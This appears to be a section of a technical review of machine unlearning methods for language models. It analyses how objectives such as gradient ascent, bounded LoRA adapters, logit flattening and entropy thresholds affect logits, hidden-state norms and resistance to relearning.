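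The membership test used by Reisizadeh and colleagues, Min-K%++, could reflect logit growth, though their probes do not measure norm. The test expresses each token's log-probability in standard deviations from the average under the model's own prediction. The original model scored −1.8 on the TOFU forget set, and the usual unlearning methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. A new method from the same paper, which also trains the model to defeat the probes, scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as better forgetting because lower scores mean less memorisation.

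A short calculation, not taken from the paper, shows what such a score can mean. If only two tokens matter and the forget token has probability $\delta$, its standardised score is exactly

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}$$

A score of −104.6 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.00009, with the rival token almost certain. Real predictions involve more tokens, and the score averages over the least likely part of the text, but a value this extreme suggests that the model is very confidently predicting something else. Evaluators should therefore check the logit gap before treating the score as a success.

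### Representations left intact or destroyed

Two other studies examine the hidden states of unlearned models but do not measure their norms. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that linear classifiers could still decode the forgotten data from hidden states. Unlearned models that shared more information about that data with the original model tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between the hidden states of a fine-tuned model and its unlearned version, for the same inputs in five languages. The similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger drop for Chinese, and then fell sharply.

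Norm growth could explain that late fall in cosine similarity. Adding a long vector in the last third of the network would lower the similarity, but so would a change of direction without any growth. The norm ratio at the same layers would distinguish the two explanations. The paper concludes that unlearning mostly changes the output layers and leaves the encoded knowledge largely intact. The high similarity in the earlier layers supports that conclusion under either explanation.

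Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, warn that logit-based tests on small problems can give a false sense of security, and they compare representations at a larger scale instead. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, summarise the finding that methods that pass tests based on logits or accuracy may leave the internal representations close to the original ones or destroy them.

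The measurements above would distinguish the two outcomes. Intact representations would have cosines near 1 on forget text in the middle layers, so the suppression would have to happen later. Destroyed representations would have low cosines on both forget and retain text, and low shares $rk$, so removing a vector or rescaling the logits would not restore them. Kim and colleagues had their models forget whole classes of examples, so how often each outcome occurs in language models still has to be measured.

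## Objectives and constraints that limit growth

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so researchers have added constraints. Some restrict the change in the weights, some restrict the logits or the confidence of the prediction, and some change how the objective responds to the hidden state. Any of these can make training more stable without removing knowledge. Experimenters can test for removal by fine-tuning the unlearned model on forget text or related text and measuring how much knowledge returns, a method called relearning.

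### Weight changes with a ceiling

Garg and colleagues pass every entry of LoRA's trained addition $AB^\top$ through a bounded function $\phi$ before adding it to the frozen pretrained matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + \phi(AB^\top)$$

The experiments tested two choices of $\phi$ bounded between −1 and 1, $\tanh(x)$ and $\sin(\omega x)$ with $\omega = 100$. These were used only in the MLPs because the attention layers were much steadier. The method needs an adapter because applying $\phi$ directly to the pretrained weights would overwrite them.

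Tanh and sine discourage growth in different ways. The slope of tanh falls from 1 at zero to 0.42 at $x = 1$ and 0.01 at $x = 3$, so increasing an entry further adds less and less to the weight change. The sine with $\omega = 100$ peaks at $x = 0.016$, and increasing an entry past that point makes the weight change smaller.

Garg and colleagues report the following scores for Phi-1.5 after unlearning a tenth of the TOFU authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model's truth ratios with those of a model retrained without the forget set. A value near 1 means the test does not distinguish the two models. Model utility combines several scores on text that the model should still handle well.

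| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 1 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference, plain LoRA | $1.5 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.28 |
| Gradient difference, tanh adapter | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference, sine adapter | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Entropy maximisation with retain training, plain LoRA | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The baseline in the last row changes the forget objective and leaves the weights unbounded. It does almost as well as the sine adapter, so a bounded objective may be enough on its own.

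The 0.94 figure also needs caution. The sine adapter averaged 0.72 (standard deviation 0.02) over five random seeds, which is below the entropy baseline. The tanh adapter scores 0.34 in one table and 0.024 in another.

The sine result also conflicts with another column. On 400 questions, a forget quality of 0.94 means the cumulative distributions of the two models' truth ratios are never more than about 0.04 apart. If the ratios lie between 0 and 1, their averages can then differ by at most about 0.04. But the average truth ratio is 0.48 for the sine model, the same as before unlearning, and 0.63 for the retrained model. By this calculation, at least one of these figures is wrong or measures something else.

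It is also unclear whether the ceiling explains the improvement. At the learning rate that Garg and colleagues used, an entry of $A$ or $B$ moves by at most about 0.05 in 1,000 steps. If the entries start near zero, an entry of $AB^\top$ at rank 4 cannot exceed about $4 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.01$. Tanh leaves an entry of that size practically unchanged, so the tanh adapter should train almost exactly like plain LoRA. The sine turns 0.01 into 0.84, a far larger weight change than plain LoRA would make.

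This calculation follows the published formula, which may omit a scaling factor or an offset. Garg and colleagues also tried a sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero. Under the formula, the sigmoid would add 0.5 to every affected weight before training began and wreck the model, but the sigmoid run kept a utility of 0.47.

The evidence that the sine adapter stabilizes training is stronger than the evidence that it removes knowledge. It kept gradient norms far below those of plain LoRA, and utility stayed at its original level at every adapter rank from 4 to 32. The TOFU scores, however, measure only outputs immediately after unlearning. The pretrained matrix $W_0$ remains unchanged in the model, so anyone who can separate the adapter from it can recover the original model.

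### Lowering only the forget token's logit

Gradient ascent lowers the forget token's logit and raises those of its strongest rivals. Sondej and colleagues tried a loss that acts almost entirely on the forget token. In the form that they describe in words, training minimises

$$J_{\mathrm{sel}} = z_y - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v z_v$$

Subtracting the average logit removes the incentive to lower all the logits together, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The gradient is $1 - 1/V$ for the forget token and $-1/V$ for every other token. With a vocabulary of 128,256, the gradient is therefore close to 1 for the forget token and close to 0 for each of the others.

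Sondej and colleagues describe an average in their text, but their printed formula uses a sum. Because the sum includes $z_y$, that term cancels out. Minimising the printed formula would therefore raise every other logit and leave the forget token's logit alone, which is the opposite of what they intended.

Even in its correct form, this loss changes which logits move but does not limit how far they move. Its gradient always has a length of about 1, so the forget token's logit can keep falling at a steady rate. The loss also acts at full strength from the start, whereas gradient ascent begins slowly on text the model knows well.

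Sondej and colleagues evaluated their methods after relearning. Most of the early experiments used Pythia-14m, a very small language model, with Python functions as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. An automatic search ran hundreds of trials for each method, each consisting of unlearning followed by a fixed amount of relearning. The search rejected any trial in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05 and scored the rest by their forget loss after relearning.

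The selective logit loss sometimes beat both cross-entropy and entropy losses on this test, but not consistently across datasets. When the forget set consisted of questions about cruelty to animals, ordinary cross-entropy had the largest effect. The score may favour cross-entropy here. The forget loss can stay high after a short round of relearning because a few rival logits are still inflated, so a high loss is not reliable evidence of removal.

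*Self-distillation* gives the logits a fixed target. UNDIAL, which had the highest depth score in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, trains the model to match the original model's predictions with the forget token's logit lowered. For the founding date of the World Health Organization, the original logits were 6 for "1948" and 3 each for "1947" and "1949". Suppose the reduction is a fixed amount $\gamma = 7$. The target logits are then −1, 3 and 3, which give "1948" a probability of 0.009.

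The gradient with respect to the logits is $p - q$, where $q$ is the target distribution. It shrinks to zero as the model reaches the target, so the loss does not push the logit gap beyond 4. The target also preserves the relative odds of the other tokens, so the model still places the organisation in the right period. But a fixed $\gamma$ does not suit every token. If the memorised token leads by 10, subtracting 7 leaves it ahead by 3.

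UNDIAL's depth score of 0.87 suggests that its hidden states give the original model little help in recovering the fact. However, the score does not measure relearning, and distorted hidden states can also raise it. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami et al., 2025) states that changing only the teacher's logits leaves the student model vulnerable to attacks, but its experiments do not test this.

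### Updates that can only shrink

Sondej and colleagues suspected that unlearning sometimes hides a capability by amplifying something else. They therefore tried two rules that forbid growth.

- Under the weight rule, training discards any unlearning update that would increase the magnitude of a weight.
- Under the activation rule, training discards any update that would increase the magnitude of the activation immediately after the weight. It does not actively push activations towards zero.

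Sondej and colleagues list both among their failed methods. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, the team's informal summary, describes the listed methods as non-robust, but notes that one of them, the selective logit loss, "actually helps sometimes". The team tested most of these components in isolation and may have missed useful combinations.

They also doubt the reasoning behind the weight rule. A freshly initialised network has many non-zero weights and no capabilities, so weight size is a poor measure of what a network can do. Shrinking the weights also need not remove capabilities. If training divides all the output weights of an MLP by ten, the ratios between them stay the same, and fine-tuning only has to restore one scale factor.

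Logits can grow even if training may only shrink weights. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to a rival token's logit and another subtracts 5. Shrinking the second neuron's output weights to zero raises the rival's logit by 5. Training under the shrink-only rule can therefore still mask a fact.

Small activations can protect stored knowledge from unlearning. The gradient for a weight is the product of the activation that enters it and the gradient that comes back from later layers. Once a neuron stops activating, its incoming and outgoing weights stop changing. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning makes harmful circuits dormant in this way, so backpropagation can no longer erase them.

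Dormancy could also make relearning harder, since fine-tuning uses the same gradients. An attempt to exploit this directly, by silencing the hidden state that the MLPs read, did worse than simpler methods based on ordinary backpropagation. A more consistent method trains a copy of the model on the forget set, which reactivates the dormant circuits, and computes the unlearning gradients from that copy.

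### Flattening the logits

Entesari and colleagues limit the model's confidence through its logits. Their forget loss is the squared difference between the highest logit and the average logit, averaged over the tokens of each answer:

$$J_{\mathrm{flat}} = \Big(\max_v z_v - \frac{1}{V}\sum_v z_v\Big)^2$$

The loss is zero only when all the logits are equal, so that the prediction is uniform. It refers only to the top-ranked token, whether or not that is the forget token.

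They prove that if the difference is at most $\delta$, no token can have a probability higher than

$$\frac{1}{1 + (V-1)\,e^{-V\delta/(V-1)}}$$

The worst case is one token above a vocabulary of equal rivals. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the formula gives these limits.

| Highest logit minus average, $\delta$ | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 |
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.02 |
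| 10 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.56 |

The guarantee is therefore strong for small differences and weak above about 10.

Entesari and colleagues prefer this loss to training directly towards a uniform distribution because this loss keeps a useful gradient when the prediction is nearly flat. A short calculation supports them. If one token's logit is a small amount $\delta$ above all the others, the gradient on that logit is about $2\delta$ for flattening and $\delta/V$ for cross-entropy against a uniform target. For Llama 3, the flattening gradient is about 250,000 times larger. Both gradients still shrink to zero at a uniform prediction, so flattening, unlike gradient ascent, has an endpoint.

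They combine the loss with a limit on damage. The retain loss must stay below $\varepsilon$, which they set slightly above the original model's retain loss. A multiplier $\lambda$ weights the retain term and changes after each step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(L_R - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. When the retain loss goes over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and retain training gets more weight. When it is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls and forgetting gets more weight. The limit applies only to retain text, so it cannot restrict growth that occurs on forget text alone.

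The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning a tenth of the TOFU authors. Forget success combines the truth ratio with low probability and low word overlap on the forget answers. Another language model rated fluency from 0 to 10.

| Model | Model utility | Forget success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.63 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.65 | 0.69 | 9.8 |
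| RMU | 0.66 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| NPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 9.4 |
| Flattening with the retain limit | 0.73 | 0.96 | 7.7 |

Flattening had the highest utility and forget success in this group, but also the lowest fluency. Entesari and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to successful forgetting, because a model with no knowledge of a topic would not make coherent predictions about it. But the retrained model, which has never seen the forgotten authors, writes about as fluently as the original. A language model that lacks a fact does not predict uniformly, so a forget success above the retrained model's 0.69 is overshoot.

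The method preserved less knowledge on MUSE's news articles. Llama 2 7B's score for retained knowledge fell from 0.56 to 0.40, while its score for the text it was meant to forget fell from 0.61 to 0.29, close to the retrained model's 0.25.

#### Flattening is also a change of size

Unlearning can lower the flattening loss by scaling down all the logits, which keeps their ranking. Multiplying the logits 6, 3 and 3 by 0.1 reduces this loss by 99% and lowers the probability of "1948" from 0.91 to 0.40. But "1948" is still the top token, so a user who always takes the most likely token gets the date. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 restores the original probability of 0.91.

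The low word overlap and incoherent text in the experiments show that training changed the ranking of tokens on forget text and did not just rescale the logits. The fitted scaling factor described in the previous section would measure how much of the drop in probability came from rescaling alone, but Entesari and colleagues do not report it.

Flattening the logits can also make the hidden states longer. Suppose the output weights stay fixed and the highest logit is 12 above the average. The model can reduce this difference to 1 by adding a vector that the unembedding matrix ignores, because the final normalisation then shrinks everything else. By the dilution formula, the vector has to be about twelve times as long as the rest of the hidden state, so the hidden state's norm grows about twelvefold while the logits shrink. This is a derivation, and nobody has shown that flattened models add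 such a vector, but it means that an evaluator cannot infer stable hidden states from small logits.

A flat prediction is therefore no better evidence of removal than a high forget loss. Both describe the model's output, and the model may still store the fact in either case. Entesari and colleagues say that they did not study relearning or jailbreaks.

### Entropy with a stopping point

Entropy is another way to put a ceiling on confidence. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train the entropy of each prediction on forget text up to a threshold and then stop. With $H(p_t)$ for the entropy at token $t$ and $N$ for the number of tokens, the loss is

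$$J_{\mathrm{clamp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

The highest possible entropy is $\log V$, and $\tau$ is the fraction of it that counts as forgotten. Once a token reaches this threshold, its gradient is exactly zero, whereas plain entropy maximisation keeps disturbing the model's weights for tokens whose predictions are already close to uniform. The threshold also addresses the averaging problem, because one very uncertain token cannot compensate for another that the model still predicts confidently.

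However, the memorised token can keep a high probability even when the entropy is high. For example, with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an illustrative threshold of $\tau = 0.8$, the required entropy is 8.3 nats. A model can reach this by spreading its probability evenly over about 4,000 tokens, or by giving the memorised token a probability of 0.25 and spreading the rest evenly over the other tokens. In the second case, every other token has a probability of about 0.00002, and the memorised token's logit is 9.3 higher than theirs. The loss is zero, but the model still outputs the memorised text whenever it picks the most likely token.

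In practice, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' models went past that point. After unlearning 10% of the TOFU authors, their version of Llama-3.2-1B gave the forget answers an average probability of 0.009 and had a word overlap of 0.04, compared with 0.116 and 0.38 for a retrained model. Both values are again much lower than ignorance of the authors would produce.

The method has other safeguards besides its loss. It trains only LoRA adapters, takes several ordinary training steps before each forgetting step to repair the retain loss, and uses a multiplier like that of Entesari and colleagues. The multiplier rises quickly when the retain loss exceeds its limit and falls much more slowly afterwards. To test which parts mattered, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues changed one part at a time while unlearning the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B. The overall score combines forgetting with retained knowledge.

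| Version | Retained knowledge | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| Entropy loss without a threshold | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 0.306 | 0.459 |
| No limit on the retain loss | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Gradient ascent as the forget loss | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| Logit flattening as the forget loss | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The threshold helped a little, by 0.043 in a single run, but the limit on the retain loss mattered much more. Without that limit, the model lost most of the knowledge it was meant to retain even though the forget loss was bounded, so a bounded objective does not by itself prevent damage.

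Flattening worked in the framework of the paper that proposed it, so the last row does not necessarily refute it. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues blame objectives that are unbounded or too easy to satisfy, but the squared difference has a minimum of zero, so training cannot decrease it without limit. Its gradient may instead be too large at the start. At a difference of 12, the gradient has a length of about 24, compared with at most 1.4 for gradient ascent, so settings that suit an entropy loss could easily be too strong for it.

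There is good evidence that this method is stable. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues made the forget set of news articles up to four times larger, or unlearned four sets in a row, the method's overall score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. The flattening method started slightly higher, at 0.58, but fell to 0.005 at four times the size and to 0.02 after two successive rounds.

The evidence suggests that the method does not fully remove the forget text. It withstood paraphrased questions, jailbreak prompts and optimised suffixes about as well as its best competitors or better, but its performance declined when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the original forget text. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that training moves the weights only just far enough to suppress the text. The pretrained weights also stay frozen, as with the sine adapters, so switching off the adapters restores the original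 model. The researchers present this as a practical benefit.

Sondej and colleagues also compared objectives after relearning, within their own method. Cross-entropy ascent worked best when they scored models by forget loss, and negative entropy worked best on WMDP's biology questions. The better objective therefore depended on whether inflated logits could improve the score. In the comments under the progress report, a co-author agreed that the drop in biology accuracy was underwhelming, and another researcher asked for longer relearning curves to check that the advantage would last.

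### Objectives that ignore length

An objective can also avoid rewarding longer hidden states by depending only on their direction. Adaptive RMU only partly does this, by making its target proportional to the hidden state's original length. TULIP, a 2026 method, acts on the normalised hidden state.

The effect on growth follows from the algebra, as a derivation and not a published result. If a loss depends only on $h/\lVert h \rVert$, multiplying $h$ by any positive number leaves it unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component along $h$:

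$$h \cdot \nabla_h J = 0$$

Scaling up the whole hidden state never lowers the training loss. By contrast, RMU's squared-distance loss increases the norm of a hidden state that is shorter than its target, up to the target's norm.

But a loss that ignores the length of the hidden state does not limit its growth. Suppose the objective is to make the hidden state almost perpendicular to the original, with a cosine of 0.1. A block can replace most of the original vector with a different one of the same length, or it can keep the original and add a perpendicular vector ten times as long. Both reach the same loss. Cancelling the original vector is probably harder for a block than adding a new one, so training may well arrive at the second solution. An extra penalty on the norm ratio would rule it out.

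Sondej and colleagues tested circuit breakers, a method of this kind that trains the hidden states on forget text to be orthogonal to the original ones. According to the progress report, it helped slightly but did not survive fine-tuning attacks. Changing the direction of the hidden states therefore does not guarantee removal, and neither does changing their length.

### Avoiding the dominant directions

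Relearning may succeed so often because unlearning mostly changes how the model handles what the forget text has in common with other text. In the progress report, training a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris also made it forget, about 75% as strongly, that the capital of Italy is Rome. The training may have weakened the model's ability to process the word "capital" in that context, and training on almost any text about capitals could restore it.

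The form of a gradient step explains why this happens. If a weight matrix takes the hidden state $a$ as input, one step on that input changes the matrix's output for another hidden state $x$ in proportion to $a \cdot x$. Suppose the step is on a question about France, and the hidden states for France and Italy share a common part of length 10. Each also has its own part of length 1, perpendicular to the common part and to the other's separate part. Then $a \cdot a$ is 101 for France and $a \cdot x$ is 100 for Italy, so the step affects Italy 99% as much as France. Nearly all of its effect on France comes from the common part.

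Removing the common part from $a$ before computing the step makes the product 1 for France and 0 for Italy, so the change is specific to the fact. It is also about a hundred times weaker, so training has to compensate with larger steps or more of them. Such a change does not require the hidden state to grow and would barely alter its cosine with the original, so the norm measurements would not reveal it.

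Minor-component unlearning, also from 2026, applies the idea of avoiding dominant directions to RMU. RMU is a clear candidate because its gradient steps also subtract what the hidden states on forget text have in common. Fine-tuning on any text that uses those shared directions could reverse the subtraction. If this reasoning is right, reversing changes confined to the minor directions would require fine-tuning on text that contains the same specific information.

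A result from Sondej's team is consistent with this. In a comment on the progress report, a member of the team describes a newer technique that removes irrelevant representations from the activations before computing the gradients. It lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% with a very small rise in the loss on ordinary text, although the training included no retain term. The commenter adds that the drop was very resistant to fine-tuning on facts that share little information with the test questions. Such fine-tuning is the right kind of test for whether knowledge was removed, but the comment gives no data from it.
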